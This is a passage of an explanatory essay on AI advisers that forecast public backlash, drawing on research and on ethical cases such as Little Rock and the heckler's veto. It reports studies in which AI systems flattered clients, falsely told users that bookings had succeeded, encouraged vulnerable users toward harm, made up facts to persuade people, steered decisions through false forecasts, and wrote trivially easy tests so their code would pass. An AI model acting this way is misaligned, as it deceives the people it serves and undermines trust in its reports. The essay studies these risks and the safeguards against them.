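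Nobody can observe what a person would have liked without the recommender, so the researchers estimated it using a recommender that shows items at random. In their simulations, a system trained for long-term engagement drove simulated users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted system did the same to a lesser degree, so stopping a system from planning ahead isn't enough to prevent the effect. The researchers note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

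A policy adviser scored on public approval over several years would face the same incentive. Drivers might come to like a road charge because the streets are quieter, or because the city has spent two years telling them that drivers who complain are selfish. If the score measured only approval, the adviser would do equally well in both cases.

### When the client is the audience

The client's approval is easier to measure than the public's, because a mayor can rate advice on the day it arrives, while its consequences may take years to appear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models how this kind of pressure affects advice.

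In their model, an AI knows more than the person it advises about some fact that affects what the person should do. Its objective combines accuracy with how well off the person believes they are, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe.

A constant tilt would do little harm to someone who knew about it. If an adviser always put the chance of repeal 10 points too low, the mayor could add the 10 points back. But in Egorov and Sonin's model, the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts. Sophisticated people filter out the predictable part of the tilt but still learn less, because they can't recover information the messages never contained.

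A simpler example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose half of all road charges are safe to launch at once, with a 0.2 chance of repeal, and half are risky, with a 0.6 chance. Phasing in is worth 72 in either case. The mayor would like to launch at once, so a flattering adviser describes all of the safe charges and half of the risky ones as safe.

| Adviser | Mayor | What the mayor does | Average benefit |
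|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Always phases in | 72 |
| Accurate | Trusts it | Launches the safe charges, phases in the rest | 76 |
| Flattering | Knows that it flatters | Always phases in | 72 |
| Flattering | Trusts it | Launches whatever the adviser calls safe | 68 |

One in three of the launches that the flattering adviser calls safe is risky, so the average chance of repeal after that answer is 0.33. This is above 0.28, the point at which phasing in becomes the better choice. A mayor who understands the adviser therefore phases in regardless of its answer and gains nothing from buying it, while one who trusts it does worse than a mayor with no adviser.

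In Egorov and Sonin's model, people who underestimate the AI's incentive mistake political accommodation for information. Their politics then distort their beliefs about facts, which produces polarisation and radicalisation. Better-informed people receive more informative and less tilted advice, so the clients who most need help get the worst advice. Being shrewd helps a person interpret the AI's messages, but it can also backfire by making those messages less informative.

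The model predicts that distortion from flattery matters most when a person's political preferences and prior beliefs diverge, rather than when the flattery confirms what they already believe. The two might diverge for a mayor who wants the charge but expects a revolt, and that mayor is also the one who most needs an accurate forecast of backlash.

This theory does not establish how strongly any real system favours pleasing answers. Egorov and Sonin show how a tester could find out, by separately varying what people say they want and what they say they believe, and observing how the advice changes. This works even when the tester cannot change the underlying facts.

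### Training chatbots on approval

The experiments on this question tested chatbots and persuasive messages, not deployed policy advisers. They can show what happens to a language model when it is rewarded for how people receive its output, but not how often such rewards have affected a government's decisions.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, open, already safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model to produce more of what earned high ratings and less of what earned low ones, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

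In one test, users asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure, but they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it suggested the trip was a bad idea, or kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong. A policy adviser rewarded in the same way could learn to leave out forecasts its client doesn't want to hear.

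Williams and colleagues tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

In another test, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An auditor who tested an AI policy adviser with a few sensible officials could miss the same problem.

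The researchers built these tests so that bad answers would earn good ratings, and they describe one of the set-ups as unrealistic. The tests involved no real users. The results show that a model can learn to exploit flawed ratings, but not how flawed real people's ratings are.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI soon accidentally provided some evidence about real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

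The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

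Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". OpenAI had trained the model partly on approval and then used approval to check the result, so the check was likely to have the same flaw as the training.

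OpenAI had changed several things at once and gave only its early assessment of the cause, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But it fits what researchers have found in other companies' data. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In separate data from users who had submitted ratings, exchanges with a moderate or severe risk of these effects received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

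Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program developers use to train chatbots by predicting which answers people will prefer. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored riskier answers higher. An adviser trained on predicted approval could therefore learn the same fault even without live users.

### Does flattery change decisions?

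Flattery is common in current models and hard for users to detect. Cheng (2026) reports in *Science* that AI models affirmed people's actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did. After discussing a real personal conflict with a flattering model, participants were more convinced they were right and keener to use it again. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security expert Schneier describes research in which participants trusted flattering answers more than balanced ones and thought both equally neutral.

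The best evidence on decisions is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants tasks drawn from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made a final choice either alone or after discussing the task with an AI.

The AI was biased towards what people already wanted to do, giving 63 percent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82 percent expected the AI to push people further apart. In tasks with a correct answer, the AI also made people somewhat more accurate.

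Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and objections the AI mentions. When the researchers told the AI to flatter more, choices converged less, though the gap was still no wider than without AI. Choices also converged less among people who used AI less often, perhaps because they had not learned to discount the flattery. Both results fit Egorov and Sonin's distinction between sophisticated and naive clients.

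So a mayor who consults a somewhat flattering adviser may well decide better than one who consults nobody, though that is a low standard for a system the city pays for. The experiment did not include a frank adviser, but the result for extra flattery suggests advice becomes less useful as it grows more one-sided. The participants also had less at stake than a mayor who has campaigned on a road charge for a year.

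The two studies seem to conflict. Cheng found that users preferred to return to a flattering model, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra flattery made an AI less enjoyable and made it seem less useful. Both findings could hold if people like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. In that case, training on clients' ratings would make advisers flatter only as much as clients enjoy, which may still be enough to hide a 0.4 chance of repeal.

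### Training a model to win over an audience

Rewarding a system for the client's approval causes different faults from rewarding it for the public's reaction. A system that flatters the mayor will underestimate how many drivers will object, while a system scored on the drivers' reaction has an incentive to find messages that stop them from objecting.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train a model to win over a simulated public. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and writing social media posts about the news. The training worked as follows:

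1. The model wrote two versions of a message, based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article.
2. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, commented on both versions and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. In the more successful method, the model also learned to predict their comments.
4. The trained model competed against the original on new material, and a separate AI checked the messages for false claims and other problems.

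The models were instructed to remain truthful. The table shows results for the method that used comments. A gain of 5 means the trained model won 55 percent of its contests against the original.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests (points above 50) | Messages with false claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
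| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Nobody had asked the models to make things up, but the training rewarded whatever the audience chose, and the audience could not check the facts.

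The evidence is uneven. The clearest increase is in Qwen's false social media posts, which rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. Llama's increase in flagged sales messages is too small to mean much, because in two of the three runs the checker flagged exactly the same share before and after training. On social media, Llama became more accurate and won more contests.

The link between winning and lying is less tidy than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen. This mismatch doesn't exaggerate the result, because Llama's own increase was slightly larger, at 26.2 percent. The sales comparison does exaggerate it, pairing a 6.3 percent gain with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing when the version of Llama that made that gain had a rise of only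 5.7 percent.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience that had only demographic profiles, such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more contests, but false claims in election messages did not increase on average. Populist language and misleading sales claims rose with both audiences. So the side effects of training for approval seem to depend on what the audience rewards, which a developer may not know in advance.

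Training on a simulated audience also made one model more persuasive to real people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, which almost exactly matched the gain in the simulation. Simulated publics forecast political reactions poorly, but they may still be good enough to teach a model to sell things. The test does not show whether false claims made the descriptions more appealing, and nobody tested the campaign messages on real voters.

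El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences can use outside knowledge to catch and punish false claims. Drivers will learn the price of a road charge when the bill arrives, but they will find it much harder to check a claim that the charge has cut asthma by a tenth. Training on real drivers' reactions would therefore probably discourage lies about the price more than lies about asthma.

### What makes AI persuasive

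Larger experiments on real people also suggest that persuasion and accuracy can conflict. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

Additional training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. These are relative increases, so a conversation that would have moved opinion by 8 points would move it by about 12 with the most effective training. Using a bigger model or tailoring the message to the person mattered less. A developer who wanted calmer reactions could therefore get much of the effect by training a fairly ordinary model on how people respond.

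The more persuasive models worked mainly by finding and presenting information quickly. Giving drivers relevant facts is the honest way to change their minds, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This can happen even if false claims are no more convincing than true ones, because a model pushed to produce many relevant facts may start making some of them up.

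Researchers disagree about how much personal data adds to AI persuasion. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 900 people in which giving GPT-4 a person's demographic details raised the odds of agreement with it by more than 80 percent. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were far larger and covered many more issues, which is a reason to give them more weight.

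Chatbots can shift opinion enough to matter in a close vote. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. But the participants had volunteered, and few drivers would spend six minutes discussing a road charge with the council's chatbot. Persuading people in an experiment is also easier than stopping a campaign in a city where opponents can reply.

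### Human advisers manage reactions too

Governments employed press officers and pollsters long before they had AI advisers. They test slogans on focus groups, release bad news on busy days and tell ministers what they want to hear. Anyone who objects when an AI adviser recommends a misleading leaflet should also object when a consultant does. Human advisers also depend on approval, since a consultant who keeps predicting disaster may not get another contract.

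This is a good reason to apply the same standard to both, but it does not make the risks equal. AI is now more persuasive than the people it would replace. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

A chatbot can also talk to everyone at once, giving each driver a different account of the charge in private. When a press officer writes one leaflet for the whole city, a newspaper or rival party can point out anything false in it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that chatbot conversations cost almost nothing to produce and have no common forum where anyone can challenge them.

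Training changes who is responsible for deception. A press officer asked to hide the cost of a charge knows about the lie, and can refuse, leak the plan or be made to explain it to an inquiry. In El and Zou's experiment, nobody decided to deceive anyone. A council could buy an adviser trained in this way and follow its advice in good faith.

One training run can also give an AI adviser the same habit with every client. If a hundred cities each hire a press officer, some of the officers will be scrupulous, and comparing their cities with the rest will expose the officers who are not. If the cities use the same AI adviser instead, they may all receive the same bad advice.

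On the other hand, a developer can correct every copy of a model at once. Within days, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model flatter users, and nobody could reform a whole profession of press officers that quickly. But OpenAI acted after complaints from users, who could complain because they had seen the flattery. Drivers would not see an adviser's recommendation to hide the cost of a road charge, and a council whose charge had survived would have little reason to report it.

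## Should unjust reactions count against an action?

Suppose a council wants to turn an empty hotel into housing for 60 refugee families. Its AI adviser honestly reports a 30 percent chance that a mob will attack the building, and the forecast is accurate. The families have done nothing wrong, and the council has every right to house them. It is hard to say how far the forecast should count against the plan, because the danger comes entirely from people who would be in the wrong.

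### The case for counting every reaction

An unjust reaction can harm people regardless of who is to blame for it. If a riot at the hotel would injure ten people, a 30 percent chance of a riot adds three expected injuries to the plan. Leaving those injuries out of the estimate because the rioters would be responsible doesn't prevent them. And if the council closes the hotel a month after a riot, the families lose their homes even though they were in the right.

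The philosopher Jeff McMahan makes a similar argument about war in *Proportionality in the Afghanistan War* (2011). Suppose an army can achieve a just aim in two equally effective ways. One would kill some innocent people as a side effect. The other would kill nobody directly, but would certainly provoke the enemy into killing more of them. An army that ignored the enemy's killings would have to choose the second way, and more innocent people would die. McMahan thinks the army should choose whichever way leads to fewer deaths.

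### The heckler's veto

The main worry about this argument is known in American free speech law as a heckler's veto, which occurs when a government restricts speech because of how opponents of that speech react or might react (Schmidt 2009, First Amendment Encyclopedia). If officials silence a speaker whenever a crowd turns hostile, opponents have a reason to threaten violence instead of answering the speech.

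Forsyth County, Georgia, once set the fee for a march by how much policing officials expected it to need, so unpopular groups paid more, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group. The Supreme Court struck down the fee in 1992. In a passage quoted by the free-speech group FIRE, it held that the government cannot burden speech "simply because it might offend a hostile mob". An AI adviser that counted the cost of policing against a march would be making the same calculation as the county.

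The U.S. Supreme Court case *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) concerned the Little Rock, Arkansas, school board's plan to end racial segregation in stages, starting with nine Black students at Central High School in September 1957. No crowd had gathered, and nobody had threatened violence over the plan, until the governor sent the Arkansas National Guard to keep the students out. After a court ordered the Guard to stop, a crowd formed that the police struggled to control, and the police removed the students. The president then sent federal troops, and eight of the nine students stayed for the rest of the school year.

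In February 1958 the board asked a district court to let it send the Black students back to segregated schools and postpone the desegregation plan. It eventually proposed a delay of two and a half years. The court found "chaos, bedlam and turmoil" at the school and granted the request.

The Supreme Court accepted those findings and the board's forecast that all the students, white and Black, would get a worse education if the turmoil continued. It still unanimously refused the delay, because the Black students' rights were not to be "sacrificed or yielded to the violence and disorder". Schools could ask for more time to deal with practical problems such as buildings and transport, but hostility to desegregation was not a valid reason for delay.

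The Court stressed that state officials had brought about the violence and that the state could also bring it under control, so the ruling applies less clearly to a council facing a mob that no official has encouraged. Resistance also continued after the ruling, when the governor closed the city's public high schools for the whole next school year. The Court was right to refuse the delay, but a good adviser would still have warned the board that this could happen.

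Martin Luther King Jr. made the moral argument in *Letter from the Birmingham City Jail* (1963). White clergymen had called the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, "unwise and untimely" and condemned them for leading to violence. King replied that this was like condemning a robbed man because his money had led to the robbery, and wrote that "society must protect the robbed and punish the robber." He distrusted advice to wait, which in his experience had almost always meant "never". Birmingham's Black leaders had suspended demonstrations once in return for shopkeepers' promises to remove humiliating racial signs, but the signs stayed up.

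The comparison with robbery is inexact because a man carrying money isn't trying to provoke anyone, whereas King's campaign deliberately created tension to force the city to negotiate. King did consider how people would react, but this changed only the campaign's dates, not its demands. The campaign chose the Easter shopping season because a boycott would then put the most pressure on shopkeepers. It also waited until after a local election and its run-off, so that nobody could use the demonstrations to confuse the issues.

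### Yielding to threats

A council that gives in to one mob may face more. Suppose that housing the families would bring the city 30 units of benefit and a riot would do 120 units of harm. With a 30 percent chance of a riot, the expected harm is 36 units, so opening the hotel leaves the city 6 units worse off than dropping the plan. An adviser that considers only this decision recommends dropping the plan.

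Now suppose that if the council retreats, opponents will threaten its next housing project, also worth 30, and have an even chance of stopping it. Retreating then loses an expected 15 units. If standing firm would discourage that second threat, opening the hotel is the better choice because it loses only 6. McMahan similarly argues that defying a moral blackmailer can look disproportionate by itself but be justified because it deters future blackmail.

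The philosopher Thomas Hurka applies this reasoning to the 1991 Gulf War in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005). Many commentators wanted a negotiated Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait, which would have required concessions to Iraq. Hurka argues that these concessions would have encouraged other invasions by showing that a country could attack its neighbour and gain from it. He therefore counts avoiding this among the benefits of fighting.

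Little Rock provides some evidence that people resist more when resistance seems likely to work. The school board told the courts that many residents had reluctantly accepted its plan until the governor sent in the Guard. After that, the board said, they came to believe that the state had some power to nullify federal law, and hostility grew. The board was trying to win a case, so its account is not neutral, but it fits the order of events.

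Deterrence works only on people who think ahead. If the attack on the hotel would be an outburst by angry men who had been drinking, the council would suffer the consequences of standing firm without discouraging the next attack. An adviser therefore needs to forecast whether opponents are bargaining or simply furious, which may be harder than forecasting whether they will riot.

Opponents might also find an AI adviser easier to pressure than a human one. Anyone with access to the same system could ask how high the risk of violence must be before it recommends dropping a housing plan. If the system reads social media, a few dozen people could then raise its forecast by posting threats they don't intend to carry out.

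### People who cannot retaliate

Backlash depends on people's power to retaliate as well as on how badly an action harms them. Suppose a city must choose between two sites for a waste incinerator. Residents near one site are well organised and vote. Most residents near the other are recent immigrants who cannot vote and have no lawyer.

| Site | People harmed | Benefit if built | Chance that residents stop it | Expected benefit |
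|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised neighbourhood | 500 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Immigrant neighbourhood | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 95 |

An adviser that counts harm only by the backlash it causes recommends building the incinerator in the immigrant neighbourhood, where it would harm four times as many people. Better forecasts would not fix this, because the adviser can make the same recommendation with perfectly accurate ones.

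The adviser has to count the harm itself. If it subtracts 3 units for every 100 people harmed, the incinerator is worth 85 in the organised neighbourhood and 40 in the immigrant one. Multiplying by the chance that each plan survives gives 42.5 and 38, which reverses the ranking in favour of the organised neighbourhood. At 2 units per 100 people the ranking would not reverse, so the answer depends on a value judgement that no forecast can supply. Leaving the politics to the client, as some advisers prefer, doesn't solve the problem, because a mayor who wants to be re-elected has the same reason to put the incinerator near the people who cannot vote.

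The Little Rock students were in a similar position. Their opponents could disrupt a school of more than two thousand pupils, which was far more turmoil than nine teenagers and their families could have caused if the board had sent them away. Choosing the option with the least expected disorder would therefore have favoured segregation. The students did have lawyers, and a court willing to consider what they were owed.

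In war, an adviser that counts only retaliation can end up favouring extreme violence. In Zhukov's curve for Chechnya, rebel attacks are rare both when the army stops its operations and when repression becomes overwhelming, so an adviser told only to minimise rebel violence has no reason to prefer stopping. If the client has ruled out a complete halt, the adviser may recommend overwhelming force over any modest reduction, because people under that much repression can no longer fight back.

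Zhukov's estimate for such high levels of force is shaky, but better evidence that overwhelming force suppresses rebellion would only strengthen the recommendation to use it. To prevent that recommendation, the client has to give civilian harm its own weight or forbid such methods.

### When the feared backlash doesn't come

People sometimes give up a just policy for fear of a reaction that would never have happened. Before the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, commentators on both sides warned that moving too fast would turn the public against gay people. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) tested this fear in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, defining opinion backlash as a large, lasting shift in opinion against a policy or group in response to an event that threatens the status quo.

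In the experiment, researchers gave each participant one of four invented news stories at random. In one, a court in Oregon legalised same-sex marriage, and in another the state legislature did. A third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth, about gun control, served as a comparison. The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt towards gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

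*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016), the researchers' later account, reports 2,402 participants. Those who read about gay rights were no more hostile than those who read about gun control, even among evangelical Christians and people who strongly favoured social hierarchy, the groups that seemed most likely to react.

Invented stories might be too mild to anger anyone, so the researchers also used a real event. On a single day in June 2013, the Supreme Court issued two rulings that expanded gay rights, one of which restored same-sex marriage in California. The researchers surveyed a new sample over the following days and found almost no change in opinion.

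Bishin and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is "no empirical support" for opinion backlash over gay marriage. *Elite Mobilization* (2019), a follow-up from the same group, cites studies that found lower public support for gay rights after several earlier court rulings. The group's experiments also measured opinions, and opponents can act even when no one's opinion changes.

This probably happened in Iowa, where the state supreme court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009 and voters removed three of its judges the next year. *Elite Mobilization* analyses campaign contributions and how many voters left the judges' part of the ballot blank. It argues that organised opponents of gay rights mobilised people who already agreed with them. *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021) extends the argument to supposed backlash against gay rights more generally.

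A hostile campaign unseated the judges, which makes this a backlash by the broader definition an adviser needs, though not by the researchers' definition. An adviser that relied on opinion polls could have missed the danger. But the ruling survived, so the campaign hurt the judges more than the policy.

Wind turbines in Ontario are a clearer example of voters punishing a policy. The province's Liberal government had promoted wind power with a law that took away local councils' power to block turbines. Because turbines were built where the wind was strong, the political scientist Leah Stokes could separate their effect from that of local politics in a 2016 study in the *American Journal of Political Science*. Turbines reduced the governing party's vote by between 4 and 10 percent in areas within about 3 kilometres. Voters did not punish the federal branch of the party, which was not responsible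 for the policy.

Climate policy was broadly popular, so an adviser that looked only at the provincial average would have missed this reaction too. Asking who was organised and who would bear the burden would have helped more in both cases. The Ontario voters had a more reasonable complaint than a mob outside a hotel, because they had lost their say over what companies built next to their homes.

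### When someone else does the harm

Philosophers of war have examined wrongful reactions in detail because armies often provoke their enemies into atrocities. A war is proportionate if the good it does is worth the harm it is responsible for. They disagree about whether that harm includes what the enemy chooses to do in response.

Suppose a military intervention would save 100 people from a massacre but accidentally kill 20 civilians. It also has an 80 percent chance of provoking the enemy into killing 200 others, or 160 expected deaths. If *w* is the weight given to provoked deaths, the intervention counts as causing 20 + 160*w* deaths. If proportionality is treated as a simple comparison of lives, the views differ as follows.

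| Weight of provoked deaths | Deaths counted | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|
| None (*w* = 0) | 20 | Yes |
| Discounted (for example, *w* = 0.3) | 68 | Yes |
| Full (*w* = 1) | 180 | No |

The intervention passes as long as *w* is below 0.5. The 80 percent already allows for the chance that the enemy won't react, so *w* is a further discount because someone else makes the choice.

Giving provoked deaths no weight has absurd results. Bazargan (2012), in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, imagines two ways of saving ten people. One kills an innocent person, and the other leads someone else to kill a million people. If those million deaths don't count, we have to choose the second. Hurka objects that this view would have allowed NATO to challenge the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 even if it knew that nuclear war would follow.

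Giving unjust reactions full weight lets wicked people protect themselves with threats. McMahan imagines an evil person who can kill millions by pressing a button and will do so whenever anyone resists. If those deaths count fully, nobody may resist. McMahan still sees much in favor of full weight, because of the example of the two equally effective ways to win. Discounting unjust reactions would make decent people less vulnerable to this blackmail but could not protect them completely, since a big enough threat outweighs any discount.

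Bazargan thinks it is too demanding to give full weight to the harms an action provokes. If the Allies had to count everything Nazi Germany did in response to their resistance, even the war against Germany might have been disproportionate. Counting provoked harm does not excuse the people who commit it, though. Bazargan points out that insurgents remain fully responsible for their killings even if an army should have foreseen them, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

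Hurka considers several forms of discount. One applies only when the person who makes the wrongful choice is also its victim, such as a suicide bomber or a volunteer human shield. Another also covers choices that merely increase the harm our own act does, as when a government fails to repair water plants after a bombing. Hurka finds no decisive argument for any of these views and leaves the question open, although Bazargan describes him as a defender of discounting.

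Self-defense is a particularly hard case. Hurka argues that someone may fight off an attacker even if the attacker will then take out his frustration on weaker victims. But in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, McMahan holds that even Ukraine, the victim of an unjust invasion, must weigh the risk of provoking nuclear escalation, which may make it wrong to pursue some of its just goals.

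Bazargan's most useful suggestion for an adviser is that the weight an unjust reaction deserves depends on who the client is. Suppose the police could catch a serial killer by arming and releasing a less prolific one who hates him. Bazargan thinks they must not do so, even if it would save lives, because protecting people from murderers is their job. For the police, provoking a killing is as bad as causing one by accident. An occupying army governs the people under its control and so has a similar duty. Bazargan concludes that the United States should have given full weight to the civilian deaths that insurgents caused in occupied Iraq.

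A council, too, has a duty to protect its residents, so it can't discount injuries from a riot at the hotel just because the rioters would be to blame. But it may have the same duty to the refugee families, who could be sleeping in a crowded shelter while it decides. Counting the injuries in full therefore doesn't mean the council should abandon the families.

### What the council should do about the hotel

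A single figure of 30 percent can combine very different complaints. Some neighbours may be angry because the local clinic already has a six-week wait, and others because they don't want foreigners nearby. The council can separate these complaints by asking whether each would deserve an answer if the people making it had no power to riot. The complaint about the clinic would, and more doctors might solve the problem. The forecast is useful as evidence of a real grievance only if the adviser reports why people are angry as well as how likely they are to attack.

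Hostility to refugees as such is a harm the council should prepare for. In the Little Rock case, the school board asked the Supreme Court, among other things, whether the district had a duty to use the courts and other means to quell the violence. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Cooper v. Aaron Brief for Respondents*, filed for the students, pointed to evidence that a few ringleaders had caused much of the trouble and that stricter discipline could have prevented it. Suppose policing the hotel costs the council 5 units and cuts the chance of a riot from 30 to 10 percent. The expected harm from a riot falls from 36 units to 12, and opening the hotel goes from a net loss of 6 units to a net gain of 13. The council gains this by using the forecast to prepare, without conceding anything to the mob.

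Sometimes the danger is a reason to give way, at least for a while. Even the law against the heckler's veto allows this. According to *Hostile Audience*, the police must protect a speaker as long as they reasonably can, but may order the speaker to stop if their protection is inadequate and violence is imminent. Officials can easily abuse this exception. In 1951, the Supreme Court used it to uphold the conviction of a speaker whose audience had only pushed, shoved and milled around.

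Whether officials can provide adequate protection depends on how much help they are willing to seek. American neo-Nazis once planned a march in Skokie, Illinois, but it never took place. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Hostile Audience Revisited* raises the question of whether the state police, the county sheriff or the National Guard would have stepped in if the local police had been overwhelmed. A council that cannot protect the hotel by itself should seek that kind of help before postponing the opening. If it still has to postpone, it should set a new date so that the families aren't left waiting indefinitely.

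## How can an adviser forecast backlash without manipulating people?

A council planning a road charge benefits from an accurate forecast of how drivers will react. But if its AI adviser is also rewarded for a mild reaction, the adviser scores higher by hiding the cost of the charge than by adding rebates. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the forecast and remove that incentive. Each still allows some form of manipulation, so a council would need more than one.

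### Separate forecasting from recommending

One safeguard is to use two systems. A recommender designs the options, and its developers leave people's reactions out of its reward. A separate forecaster, trained only for accuracy, estimates how people will react to each option.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a forecaster on a fixed set of past evidence and never rewarding it for what happens after someone uses its forecasts. Developers could not, for example, test several versions and keep the one whose client cities had the fewest protests. Any planning would happen in separate software that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the arrangement with a software patch. One program proposes installing the patch, the forecaster estimates the consequences, and another layer of software checks those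 estimates against safety limits before allowing the installation.

The design also treats most text as evidence that somebody made a claim. If a mayor announces that drivers welcome the charge, the training data record only that the mayor said so, and the forecaster separately estimates whether it is true. This would help in forecasting backlash, since governments and protesters both exaggerate their support.

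Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous forecaster, but the proof depends on assumptions about how training works. They also give requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts, but no finished method. The proof covers only harms that would take many coordinated false forecasts or very large errors, so it offers little protection against a single misleading forecast about a road charge.

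A client can also undo the separation by using the forecasts to choose among the recommender's outputs. Suppose the recommender writes 500 leaflets and the council sends out the one with the lowest forecast chance of repeal. Neither system had an incentive to deceive drivers, but the council may well end up choosing a misleading leaflet, because misleading drivers can make repeal less likely.

### When accuracy rewards a false forecast

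Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy in live use brings back the incentive to steer people towards predictable behaviour, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a forecaster can steer people this way just by reporting false numbers. In its example, traffic jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. If the forecaster predicts a terrible jam on Route A, every driver takes Route B. The forecaster then scores well on Route B, and nobody discovers that its forecast for Route A was false.

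The same thing could happen with the road charge. Suppose the true chance of repeal is 0.2 for an immediate launch and 0.1 for phasing in, so launching is worth 80 and phasing in 72. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the council launches, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16 (lower is better). If it falsely reports 0.4 for the launch, the council phases in the charge, and the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.09. The city loses 8 units, and nothing in the record shows that the forecaster lied.

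Boeken and colleagues discuss a remedy from earlier research, in which the client sometimes chooses at random and gives more weight to the outcomes of choices it was unlikely to make. If the council takes the apparently worse option one time in ten, and divides each score by the probability of the choice that produced it, the honest forecaster's expected score is 0.25 and the dishonest one's is 0.29, so the honest forecaster now does better. The random choices leave the city only 0.8 units worse off on average, but few mayors would want to tell voters that a policy was chosen at random. A council could more easily randomise which district gets the charge first.

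Bengio and colleagues propose training the forecaster on past cases. This avoids the problem because the forecaster's answers cannot affect which cases it is scored on. It would still have to separate cause from effect in those cases.

### What should the recommender be rewarded for?

Developers who exclude people's reactions from the recommender's reward need something else to reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, suggest having an overseer judge each step of a plan by how useful it looks in advance, rather than by how it turns out. This training doesn't reward the recommender for a trick that works only because nobody understood it.

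In one experiment, an AI wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. With MONA, the AI seemed to do worse by the training score, but its programs did much better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

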